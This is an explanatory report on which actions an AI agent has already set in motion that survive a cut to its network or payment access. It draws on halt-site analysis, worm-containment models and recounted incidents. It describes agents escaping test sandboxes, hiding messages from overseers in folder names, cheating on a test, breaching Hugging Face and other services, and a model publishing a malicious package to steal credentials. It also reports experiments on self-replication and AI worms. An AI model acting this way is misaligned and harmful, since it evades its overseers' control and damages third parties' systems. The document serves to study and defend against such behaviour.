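# Actions an AI has already set in motion before its networks and payments are cut

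## What does cutting a network or payment channel stop, and what does it leave running?

An AI agent is a computer system that can write and run software, send messages, place orders and move money with only occasional human oversight. If an agent starts to do harm, one emergency measure is to cut its access to the internet or to money. This keeps the agent from starting anything new through those channels, but it may not stop what the agent has already started. A program on somebody else's computer, a payment waiting at a bank or an order on a factory floor may proceed without further input from the agent.

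Which actions a cut stops depends on how an agent acts. At its centre is a model, usually a large language model, which only produces output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how societies halt dangerous machinery, uses email as an example. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request. An ordinary program around the model then sends the email, using credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open an account or service, and outside services deliver it. Perez argues that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it. Somebody can revoke a credential, close an account or sever a connection, even if the model keeps producing output.

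A channel here is any network connection or payment route through which an AI system acts on the world. Cutting a channel means closing it, though the computers that run the AI or its copies may stay on. An action in motion is one that the AI started before the cut and whose effect is not yet complete.

Closing a channel leaves the computer running, and security teams often prefer that to switching it off. Portland State University's course notes, *Incident Response*, teach students to isolate a compromised machine from the network but leave its power on, because powering off wipes the working memory, which holds running processes and encryption keys. That advice comes from dealing with ordinary intrusions. Following it with an AI agent carries a risk, because the agent can go on computing after the channel is cut, and its program may retry, pick another tool or find a second route that was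 left open.

Defenders who do not know whose computers to switch off can still close the connection at their own end, and sometimes that is all they can do. Perez recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, and about seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

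### What an action still needs

Some actions need the channel from beginning to end. In remote control, for example, the agent sends a command to a distant machine, reads the result and sends the next command. Cutting the connection prevents the agent from sending more commands, but the machine may still finish the last one it accepted. This can leave the job unfinished, even halfway through a change to a database.

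Other actions need nothing more from the agent because the instruction has already arrived, as with a job scheduled on another machine or an email in a delivery queue. The job still needs electricity, a working machine and a clock, but those belong to somebody else, and a cut at the agent's end doesn't affect them. Perez makes the same point about shutdowns in general, noting that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop requires closing each one.

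There is little reason to expect a scheduled task to check whether whoever created it still has permission to run it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information and permissions from one task to the next. It points out that a user may have authorised a scheduled action last week and no longer permit it today, and that an access token can remain valid after the consent behind it has ended. The few existing tests of scheduled or conditional behaviour measure whether an agent remembers to act, not whether it still has permission.

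A dead-man trigger starts an action when an expected signal, login or connection is lost, so a cut meant to stop the action sets it off instead.

The remaining actions are ones that another person or institution, such as a bank or a supplier, must complete. Cutting the network or payment channel does not stop these either, but a phone call might. The people who receive the agent's instruction have their own rules, judgement and perhaps legal duties, and they can agree to stop, refuse, or ask for payment first.

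Cutting the network can stop a program on a distant server, leave it running, or set it off, depending on how the program is written. A program that waits for orders cannot act without its channel. One that runs on a timer does not need the channel, and one designed to act when a daily check-in fails to arrive will be triggered by the cut. These versions may look alike from the outside, so responders who cannot read the program may have to make the cut without knowing which one they face.

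### Prevent, interrupt, compensate

A response to an action in motion can prevent an effect that has not yet begun, interrupt one that is under way, or compensate as far as possible for one that is complete. Which of these is still possible depends mostly on how much time has passed.

People use "undo" both for erasing an action and for compensating for it, and some engineering also blurs the two. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a design for agent software, pairs an action with a second action that counts as undoing it, keeps a log, and after a failure runs the second actions in reverse order. This is useful, but a refund doesn't erase the original payment or whatever the recipient did with the money in between. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between an agent's context, which is the text it is working from, and the outside world. Software can always roll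 back the context by cutting off the later part. Changes to the outside world can be rolled back only in part, and for some, compensation is impossible or its cost is prohibitive.

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state resets its memory without undoing its effects on the outside world, and can add to the damage. Ding and colleagues describe restored agents that issue slightly different versions of their old requests. Outside services treat these as new, so irreversible effects can happen twice.

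*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever makes the repair must already have the power to restore that state without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A leaked file fails the third condition even if there is a perfect backup, because an outsider has already received it.

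Their experiments also showed that returning a system to its starting state can itself destroy data. In 48 small trials with text files, they compared three ways of recovering from an agent's edit. In 16 of those trials, they restored the whole saved copy, which brought back the original contents but also erased any legitimate work a colleague had added since. In a database, deleting a table that an agent had created could destroy a row that someone else had added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it did at the start. The experiments used synthetic files on local machines, chosen to test particular claims, so they don't show how often this happens in real systems.

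Even specialists find it hard to predict which actions can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. Some of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might have observed a change and who could repair it.

### An invented case: cut off at noon on Tuesday

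Suppose a manufacturer runs an AI agent in its purchasing office. At noon on Tuesday the staff become alarmed, block the agent's internet access and revoke its bank login, but leave its computers on. At that moment the agent has four things in motion. It is using a remote session to copy files from a partner firm's server to a server it rented. A program it installed on the rented server posts a batch of the copied files on a public website every midnight. It has scheduled a bank transfer for Friday morning. And a supplier has been making metal parts for the agent's order since Monday.

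Cutting the network ends the remote session at once. If the agent was stealing 1,000 files and had copied 600, the cut stops it from copying the other 400 but does nothing about the 600 already taken.

At midnight the program on the rented server posts its first batch, since neither it nor the website needs the agent's connection. On Wednesday morning somebody finds the hosting company's invoice and asks the company to suspend the server, which prevents the next posting. Taking down the first batch limits how many more people read it, but some already have, so the partner firm must still change passwords and warn the people concerned. If nobody had found the invoice, the program might have run until the rental lapsed. The payment cut would then help eventually, but only if the agent had no other money and had not paid a year in advance. On machines that the firm itself owns, staff would have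 to search for such programs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, includes scheduled tasks and programs that start automatically among the traces that investigators should collect.

The transfer is the item most likely to surprise the staff, who believe they have cut off the money. Revoking the agent's login doesn't stop Friday's payment, because the bank already has the instruction. Freezing the account itself would ordinarily have stopped it. If the treasurer notices on Thursday and the bank accepts a cancellation, the money never leaves. Otherwise, the bank pays on Friday. Once the payment reaches settlement finality, the point after which the payment system's rules no longer allow anyone to revoke it, the firm has to seek the money from whoever received it.

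The supplier doesn't know about any of this and keeps working through Tuesday afternoon. A call on Wednesday can interrupt the work, but somebody still has to pay for the metal already cut. If nobody calls, the parts arrive with an invoice, and a firm that has also frozen its account has an unwanted delivery and an unpaid bill.

Of the four, only the remote session ended because of the cut. How the other three turned out depended on whether someone found out in time and knew whom to call.

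### Where a halt can take hold

Perez identifies six places where people can halt a running agentic system. Each has its own gap, and different firms often control them.

| Site | What a halt there does | Where it falls short | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Closes access to a tool | The program may retry, substitute or reroute | The firm using the agent |
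| The program's server | Shuts down the program there | The program can start again elsewhere | The firm using the agent, or a cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stop answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | Withholds processors | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
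| The power supply | Stops the local equipment | Outside effects remain, and logs may suffer damage | Utility or data centre |

A network or payment cut works mainly at the second of these sites, the interfaces. Perez concludes that no halt at a single site stops the whole system, and none of the forty AI-governance instruments he surveyed provides for a halt at several sites at once. He does not claim the list is complete. The July 2026 incident exposed one more site, a shared store of software components that the agents were only supposed to read but had been using to communicate.

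He places what he calls the blind spot of stop below the six sites. It consists of effects that an agent has already produced outside its own execution environment, including in systems that its owner controls. He lists messages sent, orders and payments placed, calendar and database entries, and altered records. No interruption at any site undoes these effects, and he writes that "[p]ending actions continue; completed changes remain."

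An altered record can only be repaired, but an order or payment that the agent has placed may be days from completion. The Friday transfer belongs on Perez's list as soon as the agent schedules it, yet the bank, which is not one of his six sites, can still stop it until Friday. The list is accurate about what halting the agent achieves, but some of the effects on it can still be prevented by other means. Perez's own proposals depend on this. He wants the law to require a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions, for instance by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping a deletion recoverable. He bases his account on how agentic systems are built and does not measure how often pending actions continue after a halt or how much harm they cause.

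### "You can always unplug it"

The usual reply to worries of this kind is that an AI runs on computers that need electricity, so people can pull the plug. This reply has merit. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, grant that disconnection or shutdown is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings for a model on known infrastructure. Cutting the power also stops an agent from looking for another way out, which a network cut cannot do.

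But as they point out, the reply assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. It also treats stopping a component as the same as stopping the process it is part of. In the Tuesday case, pulling the plug instead of making the cut would change very little. The remote session would still end at noon, but the rented server runs in another building, the bank already has its instruction, and the supplier's machines aren't connected to the agent's power supply.

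The rented server could be unplugged too, once somebody has found it and persuaded the hosting company. Unplugging the bank's computers would stop everyone's payments in order to stop one transfer. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz similarly compared a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally. He runs a company that sells agent-monitoring software, but the objection does not depend on his product. Unplugging more machines means switching off things that other people need, and at some point cancelling the transfer is less disruptive and more precise.

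Physical damage can also continue after an AI is disconnected. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants on which a country depends for water. Halting the agent does not immediately restore the plants, and their capacity returns over days. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an AI need not stay active throughout a chain of failures, since one action could set off others through existing dependencies. They offer this as a possibility and accept that any such claim needs a specific account of the first action, how the failure spreads and which barriers would have to fail. Without that account, the argument supports caution about what disconnection can stop, but does not show that large cascades are likely.

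Pulling the plug works best against an agent that runs on a known machine and still has to direct everything it does. Even then, people have to notice the danger and act. Perez had two language models code 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of them no stop occurred. That is discouraging but only loosely related evidence, because the incidents include deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring as well as autonomous systems, and stops were more common where the system was more autonomous. If the agent has already handed work to others, pulling the plug is one of several measures, and it also wipes the working memory in which staff might have found the address of a rented server.

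## How much is already in motion by the time anyone cuts?

In the invented case, the staff cut the agent off as soon as they became alarmed. Real cuts usually come later, because somebody has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out which system is responsible and who runs it (attribution), approve a cut (decision), and then close every channel (execution). The agent can keep starting new actions in the meantime.

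These steps don't always come in that order, since a company under attack can cut off access before it knows the source. But the company running the agent has no reason to cut anything off until it realises that the attacking agent is its own.

### What a delay costs when something spreads

If an agent does one harmful thing an hour, doubling the delay doubles the harm. A program that copies itself from machine to machine is worse, because every new copy makes more copies. If the number of copies doubles at regular intervals, the number at the time of the cut is

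N = N0 × 2^(delay / doubling time)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start.

Suppose a program starts on one machine, the number of copies doubles every 3 days, and the cut comes after 9 days. The number has doubled three times, so there are 8 copies, and a small team could probably track them all down. If the number instead doubles every hour and the cut comes after 12 hours, the delay is much shorter, but the number has doubled 12 times and there are 4,096 copies.

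The four delays add up, so their effects on the number of copies multiply. The 12 hours in the second case might divide like this:

| Delay | Hours | Multiplies the copies by | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 64 | 64 |
| Attribution | 3 | 8 | 512 |
| Decision | 2 | 4 | 2,048 |
| Execution | 1 | 2 | 4,096 |

Saving an hour on any of the four would halve the final number of copies, because the program makes 2,048 in the last hour, about as many as in the previous eleven hours combined.

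The formula gives an upper limit, as long as the doubling time doesn't get shorter. As vulnerable machines run out, more of the attempts hit machines that already have a copy, so growth slows and eventually stops. This is called saturation. If only 1,000 machines were vulnerable in the second case, no more than 1,000 could be infected, whatever the formula gave.

### How fast a cut has to be against a worm

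A worm is a program that spreads between computers without human help. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), simulated how quickly defenders would have to act against one. They based their worm on Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 machines over fourteen hours in July 2001, and used a standard model of epidemics:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and β is the rate at which one infected machine infects others while nearly all of them are still healthy. The factor 1 − i shrinks towards zero as healthy machines run out, which slows the spread.

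Code-Red tried internet addresses at random. In the simulation, each infected machine tried 10 addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. At that rate, an infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to find a victim, and early in the outbreak the number of infections doubled roughly every 14 minutes. If infections had kept doubling at that pace, one infected machine would have led to about 73 million infections after six hours, some 200 times the number of vulnerable machines.

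These figures are averages, and a worm can spread faster if it happens to find many vulnerable machines early on. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but 80% or more in the worst outbreaks. The researchers therefore judged each defence by how well it contained the worm in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

They compared two defences. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, so each infected machine must be identified separately. To keep infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after a day, defenders had to react within 20 minutes, before a newly infected machine was likely to find its next victim. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. One update covers every copy, and defenders had about two hours to react. That advantage disappears if the worm keeps changing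 its code, because each version then needs its own filter.

Faster worms left defenders much less time to react. To keep infections to 10% against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, defenders had to react within 3 minutes if they used blacklisting, or 18 minutes if they used filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within 2 minutes.

These figures apply only if every machine on the internet takes part in the defence. When Moore and colleagues modelled filtering by only some networks, a two-hour reaction was no longer enough. With filters at the customer networks of 75% of the internet's component networks, the original worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against a worm trying 100 addresses a second, filters at the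 top 100 providers could not hold infections below 18%, however quickly the providers reacted. Those providers covered 99.7% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still spread through the few they missed.

The exact times apply to worms that guess addresses at random on the internet of 2001, and an AI agent that searches for leaked passwords would spread at a different rate. The result about coverage is more general, so if a cut leaves one route open, making the cut faster may not help much.

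The Slammer worm of January 2003 is the fastest of the measured cases. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes, before most organisations could have gathered the right people on a call.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents shows how long each of the four delays can be at a company that builds these systems and has its own security team. The doubling formula doesn't describe this incident because the agents did not spread like a worm.

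OpenAI trained and tested the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to control their internet access. The agents could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a message there for other agents on May 12. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

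On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised OpenAI that it didn't need to stop the test. The agents kept their access until July 5, when responders investigated an outage the agents had caused and found unauthorised accounts and programs. The agents' dwell time, meaning how long intruders stay inside a system before anyone detects them, was either one day or nine, depending on whether an alert that didn't lead to a cut counts as detection.

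OpenAI then made its first cut. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought up a rebuilt version that blocked the routes it knew about. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board, this time with the messages written into folder names.

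On July 9, the agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing service. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of the application as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". The agents were looking for the answers to their test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. Early on Saturday, July 11, they tricked one of Hugging Face's servers into revealing passwords, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, groups of machines that run as one system.

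noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed for each day. There were 7,677 on July 11 alone, or about 320 an hour. Many of these were minor or failed attempts, so they don't measure damage, but they do indicate how much an agent can try while people are deciding what to do.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access to its systems on Monday, July 13. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion.

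OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An alert about OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 UTC on July 19 led it to the answer. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. OpenAI found that in the meantime, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a company store, taken full control of a machine underneath Artifactory, and created a new administrator account.

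On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved on an outside platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and had also found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server. That was how the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after it had cut off access.

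METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that they developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. These figures leave out the activity in May and June because OpenAI chose which period counted as part of the incident.

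### What the agents left behind

By the time of the cut, the agents had left files, programs and stolen credentials on several companies' systems. In a disclosure quoted by The Hacker News, OpenAI said that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. They used one to relay traffic and stage attacks, and another to store data, including stolen credentials and attack code. They only read from the other two. The agents had also copied a private archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page on the site.

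Inside Hugging Face, the agents had installed a program on production servers, where it checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. They executed code on 41 production servers in all. Removing the dataset would have cut off new commands but left the program on the servers.

The stolen credentials were a bigger problem, because they can keep working from any connection until someone cancels them. The agents had collected keys to Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. In its disclosure, Hugging Face reports that it closed the flaws the agents used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*, in Mexico Business News, reports that Hugging Face eventually had to rebuild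 about a third of its infrastructure.

In an incident at OpenAI on July 19, agents found an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging credentials in Artifactory's storage. Other agents, running on a different model, had left all of this there days earlier. The later agents used it to make themselves administrators. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the later ones didn't need any of their programs to still be running.

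Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's storage with their own version, which a test machine would have run automatically the next time it requested the original. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, so responders apparently still had time to stop it from running, although the agents had already finished their part.

Early on July 20, OpenAI shut down six groups of containers the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories they had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. It then rebuilt the compromised cluster, its database and its storage, and removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also preserved the files on the outside platform before removing them.

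### Which delays can get shorter

Automation has already shortened detection. Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and then to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of days. It lost some time at first because commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code, and it had to switch to a model it could run itself. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

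OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but when an alert reached the right people on June 27, the test continued.

Software can also speed up the shutdown itself. OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given kind across the company at once. In July it had to find each one separately. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of models involved, but then found one more version, which it shut down on July 29, nine days after it had identified its agents as the likely source. Even if the new tools work instantly, someone will have to know everything that should be connected to them.

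Attribution is harder to automate because the evidence may be split between organisations. Hugging Face had records of the attack and OpenAI had records of its agents, but neither could identify the source until they compared records. Software could match credentials and server names within seconds, but someone has to be willing to show another company evidence of a security failure. The records may also be unreliable. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors use.

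The decision to cut depends most on human authority. The reaction time used by Moore and colleagues covers detecting a worm, passing on the information and activating the block, but includes no time for anyone to approve it. That may be acceptable for filtering out a worm, but cutting off a company's research systems or bank account can do serious harm if the alarm is false, so somebody usually has to take responsibility for it.

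A company can still decide in advance what to do when people are unsure. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Stopping would therefore have been the default on June 27, when the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. A 30-minute review would have been short enough to matter at Hugging Face, where the intrusion took days. If a program doubled every hour, there would be about 41% more copies by the end of the review, and a worm as fast as Slammer would already have finished spreading.

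## Can programs and AI agents on other machines carry on after the cut?

Many of them can. The program that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers needed the agents to keep sending it commands. A program doesn't need this if it already holds its instructions or can get new ones from a language model.

The result also depends on which connection people cut. If they block only the agent's own connection, the other machines running its programs stay online. Isolating one of those machines also cuts off the programs on it, but only someone who knows about the machine and has authority over it can do that.

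### What a program needs to keep working

LameHug, an information-stealing program, depends on a language model that runs elsewhere. Ukraine's computer emergency response team found it in July 2025, attached to emails that impersonated ministry officials. According to The Hacker News (2025), it uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from China's Alibaba. The infected computer sends requests over the internet to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy of the model, and the model returns commands for LameHug to run. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the program as the first known malware to build a language model into an attack in this way, and attributes it to the hacking group APT28.

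If an AI agent had planted a program like LameHug, cutting the agent's connection would not stop the program, because the infected computer requests commands directly from the company hosting the model. Isolating that computer would stop new commands from arriving. The hosting company could also block the account used for the requests, which would cut off every infected computer using that account, even if nobody knew where those computers were. Anyone can download an open model and host it elsewhere, but the programs already installed would need the new address.

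A program that runs its model on the infected computer doesn't need a hosting company. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that researchers at New York University built in 2025, used an open model that can run this way. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes another prototype that needed no outside infrastructure and worked, with some help from its developer, on a gaming desktop. Most computers have neither a language model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one, so the developer thought the technique would work only on high-end workstations and new PCs with dedicated AI hardware.

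Ordinary code needs no AI model and runs on almost any computer, but it can't deal with anything its author did not anticipate. The program that posted stolen files at midnight in the invented case was ordinary code. If the website had started refusing uploads, the program would have failed every night, whereas one with a working model might have found another website.

| What the program relies on | If people cut the agent's connection | If people isolate the infected machine | What else can end it |
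|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | It carries on | It gets no new commands, but may finish the last ones | The hosting company blocks its requests |
| A model on the same machine | It carries on | It can still plan and do local work | Somebody removes the model or the program |
| Ordinary code with stored instructions | It carries on | It can still do local work, but uploads fail | Somebody removes the program |

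Switching off the machine stops all three, at least until somebody switches it on again.

### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

In 2026, a model released ordinary code onto the internet during a test, and other people's computers ran it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a security exercise built by an outside partner. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the exercise's fictional company to install it.

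The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into the company's database.

Cutting the model's connection just after the upload would have prevented the database break-in, because the model carried that out itself. The 15 installations would still have happened, since PyPI was distributing the package and other organisations' machines were running it. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, which stopped further downloads but could not cancel the stolen credentials or undo what the code had done on the 15 systems.

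A payment cut would have made no difference. The model looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account, but found none and used a free email provider instead.

Anthropic discovered the incident in late July, when it reviewed records of old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It found unauthorised access to three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic first reported that the model had believed it was in a simulation, but in a later assessment it regretted making such a strong claim and judged that the model's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so people could not have relied on the model to stop the attack on its own.

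The model never tried to copy itself to another machine. Researchers have separately tested whether an agent could do so and what the copy would then depend on.

### Copying a whole model to another machine

A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), software to run the model, a harness (the program that lets the model use tools), and a prompt with its instructions. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their main models on their own servers, so an agent that uses one of these models over the internet can't simply take the weights along, as it could with an open-weight model.

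*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to another machine. The researchers, at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a complete model and harness there. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered a test request.

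| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These figures leave out attempts in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 out of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its attempts. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing a Qwen model, not Claude itself. Anthropic could stop answering the Claude agent's requests, but the Qwen copy would keep running.

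In most successful attempts, the agent transferred the weights directly from its own machine, and the finished copy needed nothing from outside. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and the largest Qwen model was about 119 gigabytes. A cut during that time can interrupt the replication, since a model with half its weights missing will not run. In a few attempts, the agent had the new machine download the weights from Hugging Face. That download might finish even after the agent is cut off, but the agent could no longer start the model. Once the copy is running, cutting off the original machine has no effect on it.

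The copies could also make further copies. In one run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

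This one run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed. In the team's larger set of tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19% of the time on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, with the tests on the second and third machines each starting from a copy that already worked. Multiplying these rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the third machine with a single attempt at each step. An agent that can retry would do better, and it would have more time to retry if nobody noticed the failures.

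### Sharing one model among many machines

Most computers can't run a model of this size, but the worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) can still spread to them. The worm, built at the University of Toronto and other institutions, installs a model on any infected machine that has a powerful enough graphics processor (GPU). Infected machines without one send their questions to one that runs the model.

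The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a simulated company network of 33 machines, five of which counted as having GPUs. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator access in 44%. On machines where it had gained access, it installed and started a copy of itself 88% of the time. By the end of each run, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network.

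It could reach so many with a 44% success rate because different copies kept trying the same machines. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time. But some machines were much harder to infect than others, and growth slowed as only those remained. At first, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line, rather than doubling regularly as in the growth formula.

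Help from the researchers contributed a good deal to the 88% figure. The model made too many mistakes when installing copies unaided, so they gave it tools that handled most of the installation and left the model to deal with problems.

In this design, an infected machine without a GPU depends on its connection to a model, so isolating it stops it from planning anything new. Isolating a GPU machine does less, because the other infected machines can switch to another model that is already running. To leave the whole worm without a model, responders would have to find every machine that runs one or break the links between the machines.

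The main experiments didn't test how well the worm would withstand such losses. To run several simulated networks at once, the researchers handled all the worm's model queries on a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm never had to set up its own model. In a separate test with real GPUs, it set one up successfully in 22 of 32 attempts (69%).

The test network had no internet connection, but a local store supplied software that the worm would otherwise have had to download. A worm like this might therefore keep spreading inside an office after the office disconnected from the internet. It would need at least one infected machine that could run the model, and the right software available on the local network.

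### Running a model on cheap devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether copies of an AI could run without powerful hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they concluded that small models may be only months away from spreading across household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They based this on experiments that each tested a different part of the process.

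To test whether such devices could run a model at all, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a model called Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

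The team also tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of the nine hardware types, including small developer boards, Macs and servers.

The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights, completed the sequence on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. The researchers had made the break-in easy by leaving the devices without password protection, as Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* explains.

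Anthropic did not show a small model completing the whole sequence alone. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the other open models tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion weights can do many individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Cutting the connection to GLM-5.2's server during a trial would probably have stopped the spread, leaving devices with a model too weak to continue it reliably.

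Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They base this on general measures of capability, so a model could reach that level overall and still fail at this task. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have put the time to be really worried at around the summer of 2027.

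Even a capable small model would spread slowly on such devices. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that Qwen3.5-9B, running at the speed of the TV boxes, would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host. Gemma4-26B-A4B would need 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over days. By the growth formula, responders who noticed the spread would have much more time than they have with an ordinary worm.

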